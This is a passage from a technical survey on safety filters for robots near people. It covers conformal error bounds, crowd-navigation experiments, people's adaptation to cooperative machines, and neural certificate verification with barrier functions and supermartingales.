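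With the changing margin, the robot had over 90% fewer collisions in the crowd than with the ordinary filter, and it still reached its goal in most runs. In one example, it slowed down and waited for a pedestrian turning across its path, whereas the robot with the ordinary filter cut across and collided. The fixed margin was far too cautious to be useful. It also led to more collisions in the crowd than the changing margin, possibly because a robot that cannot get through spends longer among people.

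The robot broke the safety constraint in more than half of the crowd runs. The constraint was a distance of 1 metre, so the robot could break it without touching anyone.

### Where the tested filter departs from the theorem

The theorem requires the extra margin ε, which can be large. For a 99% guarantee, γ must be 0.01, so with α = 0.01 and no shift, ε is 1. In the corridor, with λ = 0.7, this would lower the robot's speed limit from 1.3 to 0.3 metres per second. A shift term of 0.01 would raise ε to 2, and the robot would have to back away at 0.7 metres per second from a pedestrian 4 metres away.

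The paper avoids this drawback through what looks like a slip in notation. All its experiments use α = 0.01, which it says should correspond roughly to γ = 0.99. But in the theorem γ is the allowed chance of failure, so γ = 0.99 makes ε negligible and guarantees only a 1% chance of success.

The published algorithm uses only the λ from the network and does not add ε. Without ε, risk control limits the average excess over the margin but not how often the error exceeds it. For example, an excess of 0.01 at every step would satisfy the limit.

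The filter uses the network's approximation of λ, which can be wrong even if λ was calculated correctly. The network is trained to minimise squared error, which penalises a margin that is too small no more than one that is too large by the same amount. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot falls slightly short of the 99% they specified, and they attribute this to the network. They also expect both versions of the filter to do worse if people in operation behave differently from those in the offline data.

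The tested barrier depends only on positions, while the robot's actions set its steering and acceleration. The barrier's first derivative therefore does not contain the action, as with the motor-driven robot that changes its distance only through its speed. The theorem, however, assumes that the filter can choose an action that meets the condition.

The results table cannot show whether a 99% guarantee held, because the theorem applies to single steps and the table counts whole runs. A 1% risk of violation at each of 80 steps allows violations in up to 80% of runs, so even violations in 53.2% of runs would be consistent with the guarantee. The evidence for the method is therefore the fall in collisions, which was measured among simulated people drawn from a learned model.

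### Correcting the barrier while the robot drives

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, adjust a barrier margin without a calibration set. Their robot cannot communicate with the others around it. Every few moments it receives a forecast of each neighbour's path, and at the end of the interval it observes where they really went. The filter requires

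ḣ + α(h) + λ ≥ 0,

using the forecast, with α once more the function in the barrier condition. Since λ is added here, a *smaller* λ is stricter, the reverse of the convention in the previous method.

After each interval, the robot compares the condition it enforced with the true condition it should have enforced, and finds the moment and neighbour for which the enforced condition was loosest by comparison. A squashing function turns this gap into a loss between −½ and ½. If the loss is above the target, λ falls. With a target below zero, the enforced condition is on average stricter than the true one.

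Huriot and Sibai prove that the average loss approaches the target or stays below it if forecast errors are bounded and the filter always has a solution. Because the loss can be negative, an overcautious interval can offset a dangerous one, so the theorem does not rule out collisions, as they acknowledge.

They tested a virtual robot among pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos of a university campus. In one scene, the robot spent 14 video frames in collision without adaptation. With a target of −0.2 it spent none, but took 38% longer to reach its goal. The adaptive margin mainly compensated for slow control rather than forecast errors. The filter calculated a safe speed, but a separate controller could only accelerate towards that speed and lagged behind. Even with perfect knowledge of where everyone would go, the robot without adaptation spent 13 frames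 in collision.

In a second scene, adaptation reduced the number of frames in collision from 13 to between 2 and 6. Faster adaptation helped, but when η was greater than 1, the filter sometimes had no solution.

### Counting how bad a violation is

Standard adaptive inference reacts equally to a harmless miss and a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the miss indicator e with

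e·(1 + s·c),

where c is the cost of the violation, from 0 to 1, and s sets how much severity matters. With α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and s = 9, a miss that does no harm lowers the working value by 0.045, and a miss with the worst possible violation lowers it by 0.495. The bound widens far more after serious violations.

The filter requires the predicted safety margin h to be at least as large as the error bound, so the actual h can be negative only if the prediction error exceeds that bound. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that in the long run the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost is at most α/s. In the example, these limits are 10% and about 0.011.

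Wu and colleagues tested the method on four standard simulated control problems, none of which contain people or other agents. In the one where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, with α = 0.1, violations fell from 5.98% of steps under standard adaptive inference to 1.53%, and the average cost fell by almost four fifths, but the task score was about 7% worse. The proof assumes that the filter always has a solution. They justify this by pointing to recovery manoeuvres such as emergency braking, but the corridor robot that cannot reverse has no such manoeuvre.

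### Adapting a learned safety filter

A safety filter trained by reinforcement learning can be wrong even when no people or other agents are present. It estimates how safe each proposed action is and switches to a learned safe policy when the estimate falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold is a poor choice in states that were rare in training, because the estimates are least reliable there.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai's method, ACoFi, raises the threshold when the estimates prove too optimistic. After each step, it recalculates the estimate using the new observation and records how much too high the first estimate was. It then uses adaptive conformal inference to set a margin for the next decision from these errors.

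They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140.1 of 1,000 steps in states that the filter rated unsafe. With ACoFi and α = 0.1, it spent 19.9 steps in such states, but reached 0.80 goals per run instead of 1.16. Without the filter, the car's original policy reached 5.92 goals per run.

Both the guarantee and these counts rely on the learned estimate of safety. The robot never observes a state's true safety, so it compares the network's output with a later output of the same network. If the network misses a hazard both times, the two outputs match and the margin does not grow. This is one reason Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft. It limits how often the estimates are too optimistic but does not certify that the learned safe policy is safe.

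### Bounds too wide to act on

An infinite bound keeps the miss rate on target but leaves the robot with no permitted action. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an earlier planner that used adaptive bounds as hard constraints. In a simulated crowd of eight people walking towards the robot, the earlier planner averaged 102 seconds per run and never reached the goal within the time limit. The paper's own method averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten.

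CoCoNav treats the bounds as penalties while it plans, so the planner always returns a path. A second step checks that path against the bounds. If the path fails, the robot tries a set of slower and turning manoeuvres, and after those it brakes. If braking fails the check too, the robot brakes anyway and the algorithm records that it had no certified action. The theorem states that the share of steps with too little clearance is at most

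δ + r(T) + the share of steps with an undetected person or no certified action,

where δ is the target miss rate. Steps without a safe option therefore count in the guarantee, whereas the theorems of Huriot and Sibai and of Wu and colleagues assume that there are none.

The term r(T) allows for the time the bounds take to settle. It shrinks slowly, as the logarithm of the number of steps grows. If the constant that controls how soon the bounds become infinite is 1, r(T) is still about 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps. A smaller constant tightens the guarantee but makes the bounds become infinite sooner.

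Guo, Ni and colleagues tested CoCoNav in nine crowd settings with 4 to 12 pedestrians and ran each only ten times. In every setting, it reached the goal in at least eight runs and collided in at most one. A separate test of one setting had two collisions. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot but did not measure a failure rate. The calibration covers errors in forecasting people's motion but not errors in detecting their positions.

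### Errors in what the robot sees

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) calibrates the detection error itself. A follower robot has to keep a leader within its camera's field of view, and its estimate of the leader's position gets less accurate near the edge of the image. A single error bound for all positions would be too tight at the edge or too wide in the centre.

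They divide positions into three regions by how close the follower is to losing sight of the leader, and calibrate each region separately. Each of 450 simulated runs counts as one record, and the score is the run's largest error within the region. The allowed miss rates are 1% near the edge, 10% in between and 45% in the centre, where even a large error rarely matters. The filter subtracts the current region's bound from its barriers, changing the bound gradually between regions.

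In 100 simulated trials per method, the follower kept the leader in view in 95% of trials, compared with 4% without a margin for errors. A single bound calibrated in the centre achieved only 23% because it was too small at the edge. Calibrating the bound at the edge instead raised the rate to 73%, with failures because the bound was so wide that the filter often had no solution.

Each record is a whole run, so the guarantee also covers a whole run. For a run that visits all three regions, the guarantee is only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%, because the run can fail in any of them. Suganda and Hu say the gap between 44% and 95% arises because adding the miss rates assumes the worst case, and because a miss well inside the safe set typically does not make the follower lose sight of the leader.

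*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) also reduces unnecessary caution, by separating rare failures to infer what the other actor is doing from errors of the safety filter itself during verification. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this method certified a considerably more permissive filter than standard conformal prediction did.

Suganda and Hu's guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run have the same controller, kind of environment and range of starting positions. This is easier to arrange with their cooperating robots, where the leader transmits its commands to the follower, than with a pedestrian, who sends no such signals.

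## People and agents who respond to the robot

People move partly in response to the robot, so an error bound computed from recordings of them may not hold when the robot behaves differently. Suppose 19 pedestrians in the corridor met a robot that yielded early, and their forecast errors gave a 90% bound of 0.7 metres per second. With a forecast of 1 metre per second and a gap of 4 metres, the filter permits a speed of 1.3 metres per second. Training then produces a policy that drives at this limit whenever it can. Some pedestrians hurry to pass the faster robot, and new recordings would give a bound of 1.2 metres per second, but the filter still uses 0.7. When a pedestrian 4 metres away approaches at 2.2 metres per second, the barrier condition permits only 0.8, so the filter lets the robot drive 0.5 metres per second too fast.

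New recordings would correct the bound for this policy, but the next round of training changes the policy again. Engineers also need data from people near a robot running the new policy to calculate its bound, but the robot needs that bound before it can drive safely among them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

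People respond to the robot on two timescales. During an encounter, a pedestrian may step aside or speed up. Over weeks, people learn what the robot usually does and change their habits. A method that accounts for the first kind of response may not account for the second.

| Approach | How it deals with the feedback | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Infer confidence in the model online | Widens predictions when a person departs from the model | The mismatch shows early enough for the robot to act on it |
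| Learn how others react | Includes the robot's own action in the prediction | Reactions to the new policy resemble those in the data |
| Recalibrate after each policy update | Adds an allowance for the update, then records new errors | A known limit on how much an update can change behaviour |
| Agree on contracts | Limits what others may do, given the intention they signal | People keep to the contract |

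### Widening predictions when the model fits badly

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) measure how well the robot's model fits a person by how rational the person appears under that model. If the person's movements are unlikely under the model, the robot lowers its confidence in the model and predicts a wider range of possible movements.

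A common formula for this idea is the *noisy rational model*, which gives action a the probability

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(a′)),

where Q(a) measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal, and the sum runs over all the person's options. With a large β, the person almost always takes the best action. With β = 0, all actions are equally likely.

Suppose a pedestrian can walk straight on (Q = 0) or veer left or right (Q = −1 each), and the robot assigns equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0. The predicted probability that the pedestrian walks straight on is then 62%. If the pedestrian veers, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of β = 3 from 50% to 12%, because veering is much less likely under that value. The predicted probability of walking straight on falls to 40%, so the robot has to leave more room on both sides.

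Fisac and colleagues combined such predictions with a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray from its planned path to obtain a probability that the plan is safe. They demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person.

The robot doesn't need to know why the model fits badly, so the method also covers people whose habits have changed because the robot's policy changed. But the robot's confidence in the model falls only after a person has done something unexpected, and at close range that first unexpected action may cause a collision. Cheng also points out that in driving the noisy rational model reduces to a Gaussian, so it has the same errors for rare behaviour as a Gaussian.

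### Learning how others react

A prediction model can take the robot's action as an input and learn how people respond to it. In *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2024) train a network that outputs the rate of change of the whole scene, including the people and the robot. A numerical solver turns these rates into future states. The algorithm refits the network at intervals while training the policy, and uses the network's predictions to build the barrier constraints.

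In one simulation, the robot drove the fourth of five cars and had to stay 9 to 10 metres behind the third without getting too close to the third or the fifth. Safety violations fell to almost zero by the end of training. A baseline that started with a good hand-written model and corrected it with Gaussian processes had no violations at any stage but earned less reward.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, equations control the four other cars, which the paper calls human-driven, and none of these equations includes the robot's position or speed. The first car follows a preset speed pattern, and the second and third respond to the car ahead. The fifth car brakes according to its distance from the third, even though the robot is driving between them. The experiment therefore tests whether the network can learn how other cars move, but not whether it can learn how they react to the robot.

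In training with real people, the learned model would be least reliable where it is most needed, because the robot's policy keeps changing and the robot tries actions that the data do not yet cover. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the error of their learned model is unknown and could be large in more complex tasks.

### Recalibrating after each policy update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* limits the damage from each change instead of predicting it. It starts with a conformal bound q that is valid for the current policy. Before the next update, it enlarges the bound to

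r = q + M,

where M is the most that the update could add to the prediction error. The method treats the policy change as if an adversary had disturbed the data by a limited amount, and uses a version of conformal prediction designed for such disturbances. The new policy has to be safe for every path within the enlarged bound. Once the robot has run this policy, engineers record new errors, recalculate q and repeat the process.

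In the corridor, q is 0.7 metres per second. If an update could raise the error by at most 0.2, the robot must use a bound of 0.9 and drive no faster than 1.1 metres per second at a gap of 4 metres. The limit is lowest just after an update because the engineers then know least about how people will respond. If the new recordings give q = 0.75, the limit rises to 1.25, and the next update starts from there.

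The guarantee depends on M, the limit on how sharply people respond to a change in the robot's policy. Recordings of people around one policy do not show how sharply they would respond to another, so M has to come from experiments with several policies or from an assumption. A small change in the robot can also produce a large change in people's behaviour. Pedestrians might tolerate a robot that passes at 60 centimetres but scatter when it passes at 50. Habits can also change slowly, so recordings made in the first week after an update may not describe how people behave in the second month.

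### Contracts with loose duties

Cheng's thesis develops the behavioural contracts mentioned earlier into a planning method. Each driver signals one of four intentions towards each other driver: distracted, yielding, aggressive or adversarial. The intention determines the set of actions that the others must allow for. Two of these sets come from recorded driving. The *expected* actions are the smallest set that contains more than half of the probability, and the *reasonable* actions are the smallest set that contains nearly all of it (90% in the tests). A distracted driver should stay within the expected actions, and an aggressive one within the reasonable actions. A yielding driver is limited to part of the reasonable set, and an adversarial one may do anything physically possible.

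Drivers may leave the set that goes with their intention only if the move reveals their new intention and avoids a collision whatever reasonable action the other driver takes at that moment. A driver who wants to force their way into a lane can therefore start to drift across while the other car still has room. From the next step on, the other car plans for an aggressive driver. In one simulated case, a car began to merge, detected that the car beside it was braking, inferred that it was yielding, and completed the merge in front of it.

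Cheng proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the robot can collide with another agent only if that agent breaks its contract. Here δ is the chance that the recordings give the wrong sets, and it does not measure how often people break contracts. The proof also assumes that the robot observes everyone perfectly, that everyone is distracted or yielding at first, and that braking is always safe. Braking is not safe in the corridor if a pedestrian keeps walking towards the stopped robot.

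In 100 simulated motorway trials with two to nine cars, no cars collided, and cars reached their target lanes over 90% of the time. Cheng notes that the lack of collisions is unsurprising, because every car was programmed to satisfy the assumptions. Whether people would keep to these contracts is an open question.

A contract still holds if people respond to the robot by choosing one permitted action more often than before. But the set of permitted actions comes from data. If drivers start to treat cutting in front of automated cars as normal, that set grows, and a planner that uses the old one leaves too little room.

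### ASRL: adjusting the barrier among varied agents

In *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the robot among agents that respond to it. Their method, adaptive safe reinforcement learning (ASRL), learns the policy together with the coefficient that sets how fast the safety margin may shrink, because no fixed coefficient suits every encounter. A cautious setting works well among cooperative agents, but the robot may never reach its goal with that setting if the other agents don't give way.

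One network summarises the last five observations. From this summary, one output proposes an action and another chooses the coefficient κ, which used to be a constant. The filter then requires

h(x(k+1)) ≥ κ(x(k))·h(x(k)).

The proof that the margin never becomes negative still works when κ varies between 0 and 1, as long as the filter has a solution.

That proof requires correct predictions of the next state, but the filter assumes that other agents keep a constant velocity. Berducci and colleagues therefore add slack and aim to keep the chance of a violation below a limit, raising a penalty weight during training when violations exceed it. An earlier method by Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou also adjusts barrier coefficients according to how cooperative other agents are, but it requires knowing their actions in advance.

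Berducci and colleagues trained ASRL in two simulations. In the first, the robot met a random number of agents, and the distance each one tried to keep from others varied between episodes. In the second, it raced against two cars that started ahead of it and drove at varying speeds. In the first simulation, the collision cost began above the limit and gradually fell to it. In the race, the cost began below the limit and rose towards it as the policy took more of the risk it was allowed. ASRL therefore had collisions during training, but its total was similar to or lower than that of the safest baselines, and it performed much better than they did for most of training. ASRL also outperformed barriers with fixed coefficients when it learned only the coefficient and a fixed controller replaced the policy.

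In the tests on unfamiliar behaviour, the car raced against opponents with other planning methods, faster opponents and larger fields. With up to eight opponents, it finished better than third on average, and it stayed competitive against a planner it had not encountered before. A collision ended the race, but the results report finishing position and give no separate collision rate for unfamiliar opponents, so they are better evidence of racing skill than of safety.

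ASRL's agents react to the robot during an encounter, unlike agents that follow recorded paths. But their rules stay the same from one episode to the next, so the robot never meets an agent that has learned how it drives.

### When people learn that the machine always yields

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, model how people change their behaviour over repeated encounters with a machine. In each encounter, the person and the machine each act either cooperatively or aggressively. Aggression brings more reward than cooperation if the other cooperates, but less if the other is aggressive. People gradually move towards whichever choice has brought them more reward. The model leaves the small risk of an accident out of people's rewards, on the grounds that people rarely experience one and tend to discount the risk.

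A machine designed for the worst case always cooperates. People then gain more by being aggressive, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of cooperative people falls to zero. Their driving simulation shows how this can raise the risk. An automated car and a car driven by a person meet on a narrow road with gravel beside it. If the person does not slow down, the automated car has to leave the paved road to keep its safety distance and may crash on the gravel.

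The second policy they examine is a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, in which both sides cooperate just often enough that neither gains by changing. The third, their own, *mediates* people's behaviour. The machine cooperates at about the equilibrium rate, but becomes slightly more aggressive whenever too few people cooperate. People then gain less from being aggressive, so they return to cooperating.

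For an encounter at a stop sign, their simulated rewards and risks imply these long-run results:

| Machine's policy | Machines cooperate | People cooperate | Risk per encounter | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 0% | 0.00109 | 57.4 |
| Equilibrium | 74% | 74% | 0.00095 | 52.9 |
| Mediating | 74% | 100% | 0.00086 | 63.4 |

The risk would be lowest, at 0.00078, if everybody cooperated, but cooperation does not last in this model. The equilibrium is worse than mediation because each side considers only its own reward, and some encounters end with both sides being aggressive.

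The ranking depends on the type of encounter. For a lane change at high speed, where slowing down is dangerous, always cooperating gives the lowest risk and the highest reward. Always cooperating is also the safest choice on a narrow road with falling rocks, because it quickly settles who goes first.

The result for the stop sign depends heavily on the assumption that people ignore accidents. Being aggressive towards a cooperative machine brings a person 31.3 more units of reward and raises the risk of an accident by 0.00031. Someone who counted an accident as a loss of more than about 100,000 units, or some 1,500 times the reward from a cooperative encounter, would have no reason to become aggressive, and a serious crash could well be that large a loss. The model also gives people only two choices, assumes that they have accurate statistics about machines, and supplies the machine with the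 share of people who currently cooperate.

There is some evidence that real people exploit cooperative machines. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. The bots were software agents in a network of players, so there was no risk of physical injury.

Mediation also conflicts with the purpose of a safety filter, because the machine has to be aggressive in about a quarter of encounters at the stop sign. In the driving simulation, this means ignoring its safety distance, which a control barrier function is meant to prevent. A robot might discourage exploitation while staying in its safe set, for example by taking its turn promptly when it has right of way, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a policy. People also do worse under mediation, with an average reward of 52.9, compared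 with 96.8 when the machine always gives way.

### Physical and perceived safety

All these methods use the engineer's definition of safety, which is usually based on distance. *Physical safety* means that the robot does not injure anyone, while *perceived safety* means that people feel safe near it, and a robot can have either without the other. An arm that stops reliably 5 centimetres from a person's face is physically safe, but few people would want to work beside it. Perceived safety also affects how people respond to the robot, since those who feel threatened may move abruptly.

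In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let users define the safe set. Their system, SECURE, learns a task from human demonstrations and a barrier from examples of safe and "near-dangerous" states. For a robot that serves coffee, users demonstrate near-dangerous states by holding their arm at distances they find too close to the stationary robot and tilting the cup to angles they consider risky. They don't have to demonstrate a collision, because the robot must pass through a near-dangerous state before it reaches a dangerous one. A network then learns the barrier from two penalties like those in GCBF+, one for negative values at safe states and one for positive values at near-dangerous states.

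At run time, the system samples actions from the policy, keeps those that meet the barrier condition, and averages them. If the average fails the condition, the system uses the permitted action closest to the average.

In a simulated test with a known correct barrier, SECURE's learned barrier misclassified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, so Yang and colleagues describe the method's safety as empirical rather than guaranteed. They also tested it on a real robot that cut food next to a person's arm. With each of two methods that lacked a barrier, the robot did not respond to the arm, and all ten episodes were dangerous. With SECURE, the robot waited for the arm to move away. None of its ten episodes was dangerous, and it finished the task in nine. Zero dangerous episodes in ten is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

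Twelve people took part in the user study. In a first session, each taught the robot to place a cup and showed it which arm positions and cup angles were safe. In a second session, they reached for a book while the robot served the coffee, and rated it after each of twelve episodes. The researchers trained the policy and the barrier either on the participant's own data or on everyone's. These are the mean ratings:

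| Policy data | Barrier data | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A personal barrier with a shared policy scored highest, but the differences were not statistically significant. With a personal policy, the shared barrier scored higher than the personal one. Participants' comments give a clearer reason why one barrier may not suit everyone. With the shared barrier, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it overcautious. Every condition included a barrier, so the study cannot show how much the barrier improved perceived safety. The "safety" column contains ratings, not measured distances.

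Participants showed their limits next to a stationary robot. They may want more distance from a moving robot, and less after working with it for a month, so a barrier learned from people can become outdated, as a forecast can.

### Simulated, replayed and live people

Much of the evidence on safety around people comes from test subjects who could not respond to the robot, or could respond in only one way.

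| Test subjects | React during an encounter | Change their habits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pedestrians, played back | No | No |
| Scripted drivers in Zhao and colleagues | Not to the robot | No |
| Simulated agents in Berducci and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Simulated population in Zhang and colleagues | No, intentions are fixed | Yes |
| Participants in the SECURE study | Yes | Possibly, over twelve episodes |

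Playback of recorded pedestrians can make a robot look either less safe or safer than it is. A recorded pedestrian walks straight through the place where the robot is standing, which counts as a collision although a real person would have stepped aside. A recorded pedestrian also never dodges to the same side as the robot or tests whether it will stop, as a real person might. Most importantly, playback hides the feedback problem, because recorded people move in the same way whatever the robot does, so an error bound calibrated on their paths stays valid after any policy change. Huriot and Sibai, and Lekeufack and colleagues, tested adaptive methods on recorded pedestrians, so their tests did not include crowds that had adapted to those methods.

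The live trials described here are small: a quadcopter demonstration, ten cutting episodes, and a coffee-serving trial with twelve people. None changed the robot's policy and then measured whether the earlier bound still held. A direct test would need the same people to interact with the robot across several policy updates, with engineers recording the forecast errors after each update.

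## How a learner and a verifier certify a policy

Test runs alone cannot rule out a small failure rate. A proof covers every possible run, as long as the robot and its surroundings behave as the model assumes. The proof uses a *certificate*, a function of the state whose properties imply that a given policy meets its safety requirement. Engineers used to look mainly for polynomial certificates. Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions, but someone must still show that the network has the required properties in every state, including those missing from the training data.

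### What samples miss

Learned barriers such as those in GCBF+ are trained with a loss that penalises violations at sampled states. Suppose a barrier for the corridor must keep ḣ + h positive, and the loss is evaluated only at gaps of 2.0 and 2.1 metres, where the value is 0.05. Three ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are enough to make the value dip between the two samples. It could start falling at 2.02 metres, reach −0.15 at 2.05 and return to 0.05 at 2.08. The loss would be zero because neither sample falls inside the dip, but the barrier condition would fail around 2.05 metres.

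Finer sampling would catch this dip but miss a narrower one. Limiting how steeply ḣ + h can change rules out all such dips. If ḣ + h can change by at most 0.9 per metre of gap, then within 5 centimetres of a sample it differs from the sampled value by at most 0.045, so it stays positive. The dip in the example has a slope of almost 7, well above this limit.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained certificate networks on samples and then tested them on a large random set of states. In every case study, the networks violated a condition at one or more of those states.

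### The loop

The usual remedy is to alternate training with an exhaustive check:

1. The learner trains a policy and a candidate certificate on sampled states.
2. The verifier looks for any state, sampled or not, where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its data and retrains.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the loop ends with a certified policy. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

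A policy can be safe even if the result is "unknown", because the learner may have failed to find a certificate that exists, or the verifier may have been too imprecise to confirm a valid one.

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version for systems without random disturbances. In one example, a policy learns to steer a car along a straight line. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5. The policy had five hidden neurons and the barrier had ten, and they were trained together on a grid of 65,536 states. Once the loss had reached zero, a logic solver checked the result.

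With the policy fixed, the action depends only on the state, so a barrier certificate B, the forerunner of the control barrier function, can prove safety. In this version, B has to be falling (Ḃ < 0) only where B = 0. This stops a run from crossing from the starting states, where B ≤ 0, to the unsafe ones, where B > 0. A control barrier function is harder to check because a suitable action must exist at every safe state. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) point out in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* that logic solvers scale poorly on such "for every state there is an action" questions, so they train a specific controller and certify it.

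### Logic solvers and interval bounds

The tool of Edwards and colleagues, Fossil 2.0, hands the negation of the conditions to an *SMT solver*. Such a program either finds numbers that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Here it looks for a starting state with B > 0, an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, or a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0. If there is none, B is a valid certificate. A small example shows what the solver can settle. The function

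g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 1.5

is a network with two neurons. It is negative for some x below zero, but a solver can prove that it is never negative for any x ≥ 0, which no list of test values could establish.

A single counterexample gives the learner little to work with, so Fossil adds random points around it and follows the gradient to where the violation is worst. Of Fossil's two solvers, Z3 handles only polynomials, while dReal also handles functions such as tanh. However, dReal may return a false counterexample when a condition holds only narrowly. The loop can then run forever on a valid candidate, although any proof it returns is still correct.

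Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark problem ten times with different starting weights. On most problems at least nine runs ended with a proof, and the successful runs took less than a minute on average. On the worst problem, five runs succeeded. Seven succeeded on the largest system, which had eight state variables and a linear barrier. None of the networks had more than 16 neurons in a layer. Larger networks and more state variables severely slow SMT solvers, so Edwards and colleagues suggest other verifiers, including *interval bound propagation*.

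That method takes a range of inputs and calculates a range for each neuron in turn. Suppose a network computes max(0, 2x − 1) − x for x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and so does x, so the method bounds the output between −1 and 1. The true range is −0.5 to 0. The bound is loose because the method calculates the range of each term separately, even though both depend on the same x. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term is always zero, so the bound is exactly −0.5 to 0.

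The calculated range of the network's output over a small region, or *cell*, always contains the true range. If the lower end of the calculated range is positive, the output is positive throughout the cell. If not, the verifier cannot yet distinguish a real violation from a loose bound, so it splits the cell and repeats the calculation on each part.

### Safe on average is not safe for certain

One way to allow for random disturbances is to require the barrier condition to hold on average. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) did this in continuous time, requiring the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h. It claimed to prove that the system then stays safe for ever with probability 1, but *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved this with a one-line example.

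If the margin h follows *Brownian motion*, a continuous random movement with no preferred direction, its expected rate of change is zero. This is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But the spread of h grows with time, and nothing keeps h above zero. If the margin starts at 1 metre and its standard deviation after one second is 1 metre, it reaches zero within the first second in 32% of runs and within 100 seconds in 92%. The average margin stays at 1 metre because runs with large margins balance those with negative ones.

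The faulty proof split time into intervals between successive crossings of a fixed level by h, and established an inequality on each interval. These intervals cover all time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely many times, so the proof doesn't cover any time after that instant. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues used the false guarantee.

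They also derive a condition that does give safety with probability 1:

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the size of the random fluctuations and α is a class-K function. Near the border the term σ²/h grows without limit. With σ = 0.5 in metres and seconds, the robot would have to increase the margin at about 2.5 metres per second when 10 centimetres remain, and at 25 metres per second when 1 centimetre remains. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs must be unbounded at the border.

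Unlimited force is not enough either. If the fluctuations persist up to the border and the push away from it grows only like 1/√h, So and colleagues prove that the system still reaches the border with positive probability. The push must grow at least as fast as σ²/(2h). Real motors cannot supply such a force, so a robot under this noise can stay safe only with a probability below 1. Safety can still be guaranteed if the disturbance has a known bound, as the robust barriers assume.

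### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, certify that a policy reaches a target with probability at least p without first entering an unsafe state. Time advances in steps, and a random disturbance with a known distribution acts at each one. Their certificate V is large where the robot is in danger, the opposite of a margin h. It has to meet four conditions:

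- V ≥ 0 in every state.
- V ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the present value by at least a fixed ε > 0.

A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a *supermartingale*, so they call V a reach-avoid supermartingale.

For p = 90%, V starts at no more than 1 and is at least 10 in unsafe states. V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most £1, cannot go into debt and never gets favourable odds. If the gambler stops on reaching £10, and does so with probability q, the expected final sum is at least £10q. That sum cannot exceed the £1 at the start, so q is at most 1 in 10. The robot therefore has at most a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target.

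This argument does not depend on the number of steps, so the 90% applies to the whole run, however long it lasts. It relies on V never going below zero, which means that a few very high values need many low ones to balance them. The averaged barrier condition lacks this property because the margin h has no lower limit.

The constant ε ensures that the robot arrives. V starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so it cannot keep falling by an average of ε per step for long. With ε = 0.01, a run lasts at most 100 steps on average before it reaches the target or V reaches 10. Žikelić and colleagues prove this with a convergence theorem for supermartingales. Their method excludes p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

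Other requirements combine the same components differently. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists the theorems that support each requirement. Safety uses a bound on the maximum, reaching a target uses convergence, and reach-avoid tasks use both.

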